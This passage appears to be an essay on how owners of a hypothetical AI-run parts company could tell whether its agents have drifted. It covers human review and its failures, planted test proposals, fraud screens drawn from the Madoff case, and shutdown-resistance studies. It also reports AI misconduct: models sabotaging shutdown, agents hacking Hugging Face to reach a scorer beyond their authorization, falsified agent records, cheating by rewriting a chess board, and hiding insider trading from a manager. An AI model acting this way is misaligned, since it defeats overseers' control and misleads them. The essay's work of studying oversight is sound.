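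The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users also often interrupt for reasons other than an objection. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. People who distrust the agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's opinion had changed.

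The results may not apply to the parts company anyway. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but the owners can't test a supplier contract before they sign it.

### Complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people tend to monitor an automated system less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. Users of AI agents are often in this situation, because they have to pursue their own goals with the agent while judging whether its steps are accurate and safe (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

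If the parts company's agents make 2,000 proposals a month and each takes five minutes to read, the owners need 167 hours a month to read them all. If only one in 80 is objectionable, an owner who has just read 79 good ones has little reason to study the next one carefully. The veto rate may fall at first because the proposals have improved, but the owners may then read less carefully and fail to notice if the company drifts a year later.

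Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

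An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used the study to justify making that check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain part of the decline.

In ordinary use, people refused 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. People can therefore veto few small requests and still have real control over larger ones. Plans may give people more to disagree with, or they may be easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lends some support to the second explanation. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.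 For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

People don't reliably reject bad suggestions even when they have to think about them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model answered 76 of 122 questions incorrectly. Participants who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

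Owners can also delegate vetoes to an automated check, which lowers their own veto rate even if the agents behave the same and the owners stay just as alert. Suppose 15% of the parts company's proposals are objectionable, and a filter removes 89% of those and no good ones. Less than 2% of the proposals that reach the owners are then objectionable. Owners as alert as before would veto about 1.5% of the proposals they see, down from 12%.

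### Planted proposals

The owners can test themselves to find out whether they are vetoing less because the proposals have improved or because they are noticing fewer problems. They could hire an outsider to write 40 proposals that the owners would certainly reject if they understood them, such as an order from a supplier they have banned. The outsider mixes these with the agents' real proposals over several months and makes sure that none of the 40 is carried out if an owner approves it.

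Alert owners, who notice 90% of bad proposals and act on 90% of those, would veto about 32 of the 40, while owners who notice only 7.5% would veto about 3. Chance variation is too small to confuse the two, because the 95% interval for the true catch rate is about 65% to 90% after 32 vetoes and 3% to 20% after 3.

Dividing the ordinary veto rate by the catch rate then estimates the share of real proposals that are objectionable. If the owners catch 80% of the planted proposals, a veto rate of 1% implies that about 1.25% of the real ones are objectionable. If they catch 7.5%, it implies about 13%. If they veto 8 of the planted proposals, or 20%, that would suggest that 5% of the real ones are objectionable, so both the proposals and the owners' attention would have changed. Owners who did only as well as Anthropic's testers would veto 5 or 6 of the planted proposals.

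The count doesn't show whether owners missed a problem or noticed it and let it pass. The outsider could ask them afterwards what they thought some of the proposals would do, asking about real proposals too to avoid revealing the test.

The test measures the owners, not the agents, so a score of 3 is not by itself evidence of drift. Busy owners of a loyal company could score just as badly. Such a score would mean that the low veto rate is no reassurance and that the owners should look more carefully at a sample of approved proposals.

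A score of 32 may be too reassuring, because drifted agents might write proposals whose faults are harder to see than those in the planted ones. If the owners catch 80% of the planted proposals but only 10% of the agents' own bad ones, a 1% veto rate on the agents' proposals means 10% of them are bad. Basing the planted proposals on past vetoes doesn't solve this, since the owners vetoed only the bad proposals they noticed. The outsider should include some faults that take effort to find, such as a price that looks normal until the owner reads the delivery terms.

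The test can also change what it measures. Owners who know that planted proposals are coming will read more carefully, so they should agree to the test in advance without knowing when it will run. Even then, they might become more alert because they see more bad proposals. If 25 of each month's 2,000 real proposals were bad, planting 40 more over four months would raise the number of bad ones from 100 to 140. The agents shouldn't know which proposals are planted, because they could warn the owners and make them look more vigilant than they are.

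The owners can't use planted proposals to learn about decisions that never reach them. If the agents may spend up to $5,000 without approval, they could avoid a veto on a $50,000 order by splitting it into ten smaller ones. The owners would have to look for such orders in the payment records.

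## Results that look too good: Madoff and Medallion

The parts company has doubled its revenue two years in a row, and an outsider might suspect it of dishonesty. Investors have had similar suspicions about funds that kept their methods secret. Bernard Madoff's investment business reported steady profits that did not exist. Renaissance Technologies reported far larger profits at its Medallion fund, and those appear to be real.

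### Fairfield Sentry's record

Madoff ran a large Wall Street trading firm and was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange. He also managed money for clients, much of it from feeder funds, which pass investors' money to another manager. His investment business, which collapsed in December 2008, was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from later ones instead of with profits.

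One of the feeder funds, Fairfield Sentry, reported gains in 198 of 215 months between 1990 and 2008, and its worst month was a loss of 0.64%, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*. Its returns were steady but not large. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) ranked it 240th of 423 funds by return over five years, but tenth by Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's return above the safe rate of interest divided by its volatility (how much its returns vary). An overseer who investigated the funds in order of return, starting with the highest, would have checked 239 others before this one.

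### The strategy Madoff described

Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion". He claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American stocks that together moved with the S&P 100 index, then buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sell call options, which oblige the seller to pay if it rises above a set level. The puts limit losses, while selling the calls limits gains but covers much of the cost of the puts.

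Suppose the index stands at 100, the puts pay out below 95 and the calls above 105. Ignoring the price of the options, the investor can't lose or gain more than about 5% before they expire. But if the index falls by 3%, the investor still loses about 3%, so the strategy should produce many small losses.

In a 2001 submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Harry Markopolos, who worked at an investment firm with a similar product, compared Madoff's results with the market. The S&P 500 index had fallen in 26 of the 87 months compared, and Madoff had reported losses in 3. In August 1998 the index fell by 14.58%, and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. The puts in the example would have limited that month's loss to about 5% but would not have turned it into a gain.

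Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, simulated the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008 with options set 5% above and below the S&P 500:

| | Average annual return | Annual volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% |

Madoff reported a plausible return with implausibly low volatility. The simulation overstated the strategy's return because it ignored trading costs and underpriced the puts relative to the calls. With more realistic option prices, the return fell by about five percentage points.

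Different options would not have explained Madoff's returns. Bernard and Boyle cite work by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang, who found that puts with strike prices close to the current index level could make volatility very low, but only with a very low return. To match Madoff's results, the three had to assume that he earned an extra 8.5% a year by picking stocks well. Bernard and Boyle point out that a manager who could do that would not have needed so much protection against losses.

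### Warnings before the collapse

Bernard and Boyle published after the fraud had come to light, when it was clear which fund to examine. Markopolos had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. He told the SEC that Madoff might be exceptionally talented or lucky, might be earning real returns by a method he hadn't disclosed, or might be running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff could have earned real returns, for example, by exploiting his trading firm's knowledge of its customers' orders.

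Markopolos also checked whether the options market was large enough for the trades. On 2 May 2000, all the S&P 100 calls outstanding on the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion of stock. He estimated that Madoff had $3 billion to $7 billion in the strategy, which would have required about 40% to 90% of those calls. He thought other traders would have noticed a position that large and acted against it. In 2005 he wrote to the SEC that there were not enough listed options to support the strategy, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*. He reported Madoff five times in all, according to his testimony as recounted in Institutional Investor's *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns*.

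Madoff claimed to trade almost entirely over the counter, in private deals with dealers that do not appear in an exchange's figures. That could have explained why exchange volume was too small for his strategy. Staff at Renaissance, which had money with Madoff through another fund, investigated in 2003. One of them estimated that exchange trading could support about $750 million of the strategy in a day, while guesses at its size ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion. The firm then asked dealers in over-the-counter options, and none reported significant volume. Madoff's counterparties would also have had to accept losing prices repeatedly.

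The SEC memorandum *E-mails obtained during IA examination* (Eschwie, 2004) contains these e-mails but withholds the firm's name. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* identifies it as Renaissance. Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* quotes more of the firm's reasoning from the SEC Inspector General's report, including "I knew it wasn't possible because of what we do." That is a poor argument, since many fund managers could have said the same about Medallion. The missing options were better evidence because talent could not have explained them.

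Renaissance halved its investment and later withdrew entirely. When SEC examiners found the e-mails in April 2004, the firm told them that the writers had overreacted and that it was reducing the investment because of its rate of return. Hedgeweek reported that the examiners still saw suspicion about whether Madoff was trading at all.

The SEC nevertheless failed to find the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. According to a passage of the findings in Courthouse News, the investigation that followed the most detailed complaint dealt mostly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. The agency's most egregious lapse, according to Insurance Journal (2009), was not verifying his trades with independent third parties.

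### Medallion's larger profits

Renaissance's own results were much harder to believe. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated in 2019 that Medallion had earned a compound 63.3% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, enough to turn $100 into about $399 million. Whyte (2020) reported in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* that Medallion had no losing year before fees and that Cornell found no convincing explanation for its returns.

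Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, dispute the 63.3% figure. The fund paid out much of its profit, so its money did not compound at that rate for 31 years. If it had, the original $20 million would have grown to about $78 trillion, but the fund's total trading profit was a little over $100 billion. When Guo and Liu treated withdrawn profits as cash that earned nothing, they got 31.8% a year.

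The higher figure is the return on money while it was in the fund, and the lower one is how fast the owners' wealth would have grown if they had left their withdrawals uninvested. Both are far above Fairfield Sentry's 10.59%, so an overseer who treated higher returns as more suspicious would have suspected the wrong fund.

Smoothness is a better way to tell Madoff from Medallion, since Medallion's yearly returns in Guo and Liu's data range from 0% to 152%. But honest funds can have smooth returns too. In 2001, two of the 41 funds with records as long as Fairfield Sentry's had even lower volatility. Both were market-neutral funds, which aim for returns that don't depend on whether the market rises or falls.

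### Checks that separate the two funds

Madoff's results did not fit his stated method. Renaissance has disclosed little about Medallion's method, but the fund reportedly holds thousands of short-term positions at a time. Renaissance's former co-chief executive Robert Mercer allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. Suppose its bets are independent and it wins or loses the same amount on each. With 10,000 bets a year, it would have a losing year about once in 15 years, and with 100,000, about once in a million years.

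Real trades cost money and aren't independent of one another, and the 50.75% figure is second-hand. The calculation therefore shows only that small advantages can add up to steady profits. It doesn't explain the size of the returns. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about the firm, attributes that partly to plentiful, cheap borrowing.

**Room in the market.** Medallion stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 because it paid out its profits. Renaissance's other funds, which accept outside money and follow different strategies, have earned much more ordinary returns. Both facts are consistent with a method that works only on a limited scale. However, outsiders can't repeat Markopolos's count for Medallion because they don't know its trades.

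**Independent custody and audit.** Madoff testified in 2006 that his own firm cleared its US stock trades (SEC, 2006). The firm also sent out the account statements. One investor who asked to bring in outside accountants was told that only Madoff's brother could audit performance. A Renaissance e-mail names Madoff's brother-in-law as the auditor instead. Either way, nobody independent had to confirm that the trades existed.

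The evidence on Medallion is less complete, but at least one outside bank handled some of its trades. According to Financial Advisor, Barclays bought the securities that Renaissance's managers wanted to trade and paid the managers a small fee to run the portfolio. Medallion then bought a two-year option whose value depended on that portfolio. Since Barclays owned the securities, it would have noticed if they did not exist, but this does not show who audited the whole fund.

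The same contracts led to a tax dispute. Medallion's managers traded the underlying securities rapidly, but the fund held each option for more than a year, so its investors reported the profits as long-term gains, which the United States taxes at a lower rate. *The Best Hedge Fund Performance in History* (Martens, 2021) quotes a 2014 Senate hearing at which investigators put the tax avoided at $6.8 billion. Renaissance settled with the tax authorities in 2021. Overseers who confirm that an organization's profits are real still have to check whether it followed the rules in earning and reporting them.

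A Ponzi scheme needs new deposits to pay its existing investors. Medallion closed to outside capital in 1993 and cashed out its remaining outside investors in 2006, according to *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017). It then kept paying its employees billions of dollars, which it could hardly have done without earning the money.

Seeking outside money is weak evidence of fraud, because most honest funds also seek it. Madoff didn't seem eager for it. He left the marketing and the incentive fees to the feeder funds and said he was happy with trading commissions. A portfolio manager at Renaissance wondered why Madoff let others keep so much of the profit.

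### The bias ratio

Statistical screens can look for suspicious returns without any knowledge of the strategy. The bias ratio compares small gains with small losses:

bias ratio = months with a gain of up to one standard deviation / (1 + months with a loss of up to one standard deviation)

A fund with 48 small gains and 15 small losses scores 3. If its manager reported 8 of those losses as small gains, it would score 7.

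Riskdata, a software vendor, calculated the ratio for 2,281 funds of the same type as Fairfield Sentry. Fairfield Sentry scored between 6 and 7 from August 2005, while most of the others scored no more than 3. The screen flagged 20 funds, six of which were Madoff's fund and its feeders. If the other 14 were honest, the false-positive rate was only 0.6%, but 70% of the flags were false. The six correct flags all came from one fraud, and counting it once leaves one correct flag in 15.

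The screen's sensitivity is uncertain. Riskdata found high ratios at two other fraudulent funds, Bayou and Beacon Hill, but it sells tools of this kind and chose both cases after their frauds were public.

An honest fund can score as high as Madoff's if it is steady enough. If its monthly returns follow a bell curve, the ratio over a long record is about 1 when the average return is zero, about 2.5 when the average equals one standard deviation, and more than 6 when it equals two. Funds that own rarely traded assets can also score high, because their managers have to estimate values and may smooth out small losses without meaning to deceive.

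### Checking the parts company's sales

Exceptional performance is a reason to check how an organization achieves it, but is not itself evidence of drift. Suppose the parts company's agents attribute their growth to brake pads for one model of van. If 200,000 of these vans are on the road and each needs a new set every four years, customers need about 50,000 sets a year. Reported sales of 10,000 sets would be plausible, but 80,000 would not be, however skilled the agents are, unless other resellers were stocking up.

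If the figure is 80,000, the owners should ask the bank and a sample of customers to confirm the payments. The agents may have invented the sales, as HurumoAI's agents invented progress on their app. The money could also be real but come from something the agents haven't mentioned, such as selling counterfeit parts. Strong results can also come from neglecting constraints, as with the AI teams that scored higher on business goals and lower on their specification.

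This test works only if the agents state a method specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. If the agents say only that they "optimize the business", no sales figure could contradict them, so the owners should ask which products, customers and margins account for the growth.

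## Strategies that humans cannot follow

The parts company's agents might give a specific reason for a decision that still makes no sense to the owners. For example, the agents might spend $600,000 on 3,000 alternators for a van that went out of production years ago. An owner who can't see how this would make the company money may conclude that it serves some other goal, when the owner may just know less about alternators than the agents do.

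### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Some questions after move 37* (Blay, 2016) reports that commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game must be a mistake, and that Lee left the room and took 15 minutes to reply. Commentators later called the move "beautiful" and "creative", according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

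The commentators had doubted AlphaGo's skill but not its goal, because the goal in Go is fixed. The rules determine which moves are legal, and anyone can check the score at the end. A baffling move is therefore either a good or a bad attempt to win, and misjudging it does no harm. A company's goal, by contrast, may be as vague as "create value", its owners may disagree about what that means, and its agents may keep the accounts used to measure its success.

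Even in Go, a move's strangeness reveals little about its quality. AlphaGo made a real mistake on move 79 of the fourth game, which it lost. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been creative. Winning doesn't show that a move was good either, because a strong player can win despite a bad one. Likewise, a profitable year would not show the owners that the alternators were a good purchase.

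### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn to follow a strategy they could not have found themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for what they called concepts, internal patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept a concept only if a second AI system could learn it from examples and it fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

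They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and then pulled it back. The pawn's new position leaves the opponent's king exposed later, though the detour looks like a wasted move. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it retreated to, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing the calculations.

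| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

Going by these percentages, the four together solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. Because Schut and colleagues had discarded concepts that a second AI system couldn't learn, the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas humans could grasp.

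The owners of the parts company could copy the design by studying a dozen past purchases with the agents' calculations, then trying to predict the next dozen. Better predictions would suggest that they had learned something real about the strategy. But they are unlikely to be as good at buying parts as grandmasters are at chess, so failing to learn the strategy would not show that anything was wrong with it.

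### Misread motives in AI research

Researchers who study AI models also have to infer goals from puzzling behaviour. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Palisade reported that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. One possible explanation was that they wanted to survive.

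Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, recreated the experiment at Google DeepMind and varied what they told the model. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the message | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
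| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda recorded compliance in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage. They counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt by the model to save its work or submit its answers early. In 89% of the cases where the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wondered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

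Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that they reduced resistance but did not end it, even when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own.

The two groups agree more about the cause than this suggests. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models and describes models that subvert the shutdown mechanism to complete a task, an explanation that doesn't require a survival drive.

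A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raised the more basic objection that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts an AI system would resist shutdown precisely in order to finish its task. The commenter added that the clearer wording may show only that today's models give more weight to instructions. The reply was that people can correct a goal that comes from the instructions by rewriting them, but can't so easily correct one that a model keeps across situations.

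If the parts company's agents keep buying alternators after the owners tell them to stop, they may be following an older instruction such as "never run out of stock." The owners could state which instruction takes precedence. If the buying then stops, conflicting instructions were probably the cause, but if it continues, drift becomes much more likely.

### The comparison with ape-language research

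In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce such a pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

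Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as "wanting" or "knowing" things. They discuss a study of cheating in games against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when a simpler explanation is that it played a bad move.

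Some of the criticized researchers had already limited their claims. In one experiment, a model traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that their result showed only that such behaviour can occur and did not estimate how often it does. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge such caveats but complain that later readers ignore them. They also say that scheming may be possible and that the risk deserves more rigorous research.

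An existence proof helps a developer who wants to know whether a failure can happen. Overseers who see an odd decision also need to know how often loyal organizations make equally odd ones. Without that rate, they can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Real misconduct with an uncertain motive

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is different because nobody disputes what the agents did. The agents were being tested on a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI's report confirms the attack and puts its peak between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

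The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents had wanted to steal the exercise solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

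METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed motivated mainly by understanding or reaching the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or other agents' records. But the motives overlapped, since 97 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

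The agents' notes were clearer about permission. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent.

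The motive still matters for preventing another attack. If impossible exercises were the main cause, OpenAI could fix them, but if the agents were generally willing to ignore limits, it would have to change their training. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing the motive. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six weeks before METR published its findings.

### Unfamiliar and unauthorized means

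The chess study had grouped together two kinds of behaviour that overseers should separate. An unexpected move is an unfamiliar means of winning, but it is within the rules. Rewriting the board is outside them, and an observer can recognize this without understanding chess strategy. The parts company's agents could also use means of either kind:

| | Within the agents' authority | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
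| Familiar means | Reordering brake pads from the usual supplier | Paying that supplier from a bank account the owners never approved |
| Unfamiliar means | Buying alternators for a discontinued van | Reading a rival's stock records with a leaked password |

The owners need to understand the market to judge the alternators, but they need only a list of approved accounts to identify the unauthorized payment. Unauthorized means are probably also better evidence of drift than strategies the owners can't follow. Suppose, with invented rates, that 60% of drifted companies and 40% of loyal ones use such strategies. Finding one raises the probability of drift from 1% to only 1.5%. If 30% of drifted companies and 2% of loyal ones deliberately exceed their authority, finding a case raises the probability from 1% to 13%.

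This check works only if the owners have set limits beforehand. An instruction to grow the business by any legal method rules out using the leaked password, but may not settle whether the new bank account was allowed. Loyal agents can also break a limit by accident, as the agent in Voroshilov's simulation did when the firm's records contradicted each other. The owners should therefore ask whether the agents knew about the limit and whether they stopped when told.

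The owners also need records that the agents can't alter, such as statements directly from the bank. METR found that about 7% of the agent records it examined contained falsified entries, though all the falsification it noticed was small in scale.

However, drifted agents may stay within their authority. If they bought alternators only because they had come to value a large inventory, every payment could still comply with the owners' rules. The owners would then need a way to judge a strategy they can't follow.

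### Forecasts, trials and second opinions

The agents could record a forecast before any decision that the owners can't follow, just as they could set targets for new investments. AlphaGo in effect did this throughout its games by estimating its chance of winning. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that the estimate was about 70% when AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, and fell sharply at move 87. Demis Hassabis, who led AlphaGo's developers, first tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only this numerical output. Anyone watching the estimate could see the problem without interpreting AlphaGo's intentions, but only eight moves after the mistake.

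A single failed forecast proves little, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen 30% of the time. If the agents make 20 such forecasts, for example that half of a purchase will sell within six months, about 14 should come true. If the forecasts are well calibrated and independent, nine or fewer would come true only about 2% of the time.

Accurate forecasts, like high returns, are evidence of competence, not loyalty. Agents that wanted to hoard alternators could correctly predict that few would sell. The forecasts should therefore cover something the owners value, such as how much cash the purchase will bring them and when. The owners can then reject a plan whose predicted results they don't want, even if they don't understand how it works.

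The owners could limit the cost of being wrong by letting the agents buy 300 alternators for $60,000 and seeing how they sell. But if the plan is to own most of the remaining stock and then set the price, a trial a tenth the size might fail even though the full purchase would succeed. The agents might also behave differently if they recognize the trial as a test, a possibility that Gemini raised in its notes about the shutdown message.

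The owners could also ask a second AI system to explain the strategy. It can read far more records than they can, but it may be too generous. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage from their report in which an AI analyst failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either had done this intentionally.

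The owners could test the second system by adding a control condition of the kind Summerfield and colleagues recommend. They would give it 20 of the agents' real decisions mixed with 20 that an outsider generated at random. If it found a convincing business reason for 18 of the real decisions and 17 of the random ones, its explanations would be nearly worthless as evidence. If it found one for 18 of the real decisions and 3 of the random ones, its explanations would deserve more weight, although a plan can make business sense and still not be what the owners want.

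All three checks become much weaker when results take years. A game of Go ends the same day, but a new warehouse network might take five years to pay off. If the agents began four such projects a year, the owners would wait ten years for the results of 20 forecasts. A trial of the network could take just as long as the network would to pay off, and the owners would have no outcomes to test the second system's explanations against. By the time they had a long enough record to judge, they would probably have replaced the models that made the first forecasts.

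## Organizations called rogue that were following orders

An organization may also seem to have drifted because observers don't know what its principals told it to do. The US Congress faced this problem when it investigated the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1975.

### Two inquiries into the CIA

*The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998) reports that the House and Senate inquiries into the CIA followed a New York Times article accusing the agency of massive domestic spying. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant". But the House committee, chaired by Otis Pike, described the CIA as "far from being out of control" and "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser in a report that was leaked in 1976 and reprinted as *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992).

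Pike's staff read ten years of approvals by the Forty Committee, the senior officials who reviewed covert operations, in which a government hides its role. The CIA had submitted 88% of the proposals, but other officials had often directed it to write them, so that figure overstates how many of the ideas came from the agency. Most of the projects to arm or train foreign fighters came from outside the CIA, which carried out many of them despite its objections.

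The Pike Committee pointed out a gap in this evidence. The CIA's director decided which of the agency's projects were sensitive enough to need the president's attention, so the files could show that the agency obeyed the orders in them, but not what it did without asking.

The Senate's Church Committee investigated alleged plots against five foreign leaders and heard more than 75 witnesses. Its report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), concludes that American officials plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but leaves open whether any president authorized the plots. The CIA might have acted without express authority, or a president might have given an order that stayed hidden. The committee held the presidents responsible either way, because they should have known about the plots.

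The evidence on Lumumba shows why the question stayed open. In August 1960, an adviser told the officials who reviewed covert operations that President Eisenhower felt strongly about the need for "straightforward action". The next day the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled the agency's officer in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was an urgent objective. Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations, took the cable as indirectly saying that the president wanted Lumumba killed, but the word could also have meant removal from office.

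The CIA sent poison to the Congo to kill Lumumba but apparently never used it, and his Congolese rivals killed him in early 1961. The Church Committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorized the plot, but it made no finding because other officials contradicted this and the minutes were unclear. It had less evidence of a presidential order to kill Castro. Richard Helms, Bissell's successor, testified that nobody had expressly authorized him to kill Castro, but he remembered intense pressure to act against Castro's government.

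*The President's Office*, a chapter of the Church Committee's 1976 final report, describes the intelligence agencies as instruments that presidents used and sometimes abused. That is closer to Pike's view than to the image of the agencies as a rogue elephant.

### How deniable orders work

"Plausible denial" originally meant hiding American involvement from other countries. According to the Church Committee, officials extended it to protect presidents from responsibility within their own government. In its strongest form it has four steps:

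1. The principal states a broad goal or hints at what he wants.
2. The agency works out what to do and keeps the details from the principal, so that he can deny knowing them.
3. Nobody writes down a clear order, or somebody later destroys the notes.
4. If the operation becomes public, investigators find what the agency did but no order to do it.

An obedient agency then looks like one that acted alone. For example, a CIA officer's notes quoted Bissell as saying that the White House had twice urged him to create a capability for assassination. The notes no longer existed by 1975, and the committee knew of the quotation only from a 1967 internal CIA report. Helms, by then the CIA's director, had commissioned that report and preserved it, but he had ordered the destruction of its working papers.

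The principal benefits when people call an obedient organization rogue. According to the Church Committee, Helms described the group that reviewed covert operations as a "circuit-breaker" that kept them from exploding in the president's face. If nobody can connect the president to a failed operation, he can let the agency take the blame. He has little reason to correct people who call the agency rogue, and he might make the accusation himself in bad faith.

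Witnesses disagreed about how often presidents were left uninformed. Bromley Smith, a former National Security Council official, said the government was authorized to do some things without telling the president. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, testified that the president had personally approved every covert operation from 1972 to 1974, and almost certainly those in earlier periods too.

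Deniable orders can also hide real disobedience, because an official who acted alone can claim unwritten approval. Helms and a colleague didn't tell John McCone, who replaced Dulles as director, that the CIA was using gangsters to try to kill Castro. They argued that Dulles had already approved the project. The Church Committee called this "floating authorization" and said new officials should have the chance to review such decisions.

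Hints can also be misunderstood. The committee thought that people experienced in covert operations might have taken urgent language to mean killing, while other officials might not have. An agency could then act against its principal's wishes while believing it was obeying.

The more often principals leave their orders unwritten, the weaker the lack of a written order is as evidence that an operation was unauthorized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 sensitive operations are unauthorized and none of those 20 has a written order. If principals leave 2% of their orders unwritten, about 20 of the 980 authorized operations also lack one, so about half of the operations without a written order are unauthorized. If principals leave 30% unwritten, 294 authorized operations lack one, and the unauthorized share falls to about 6%.

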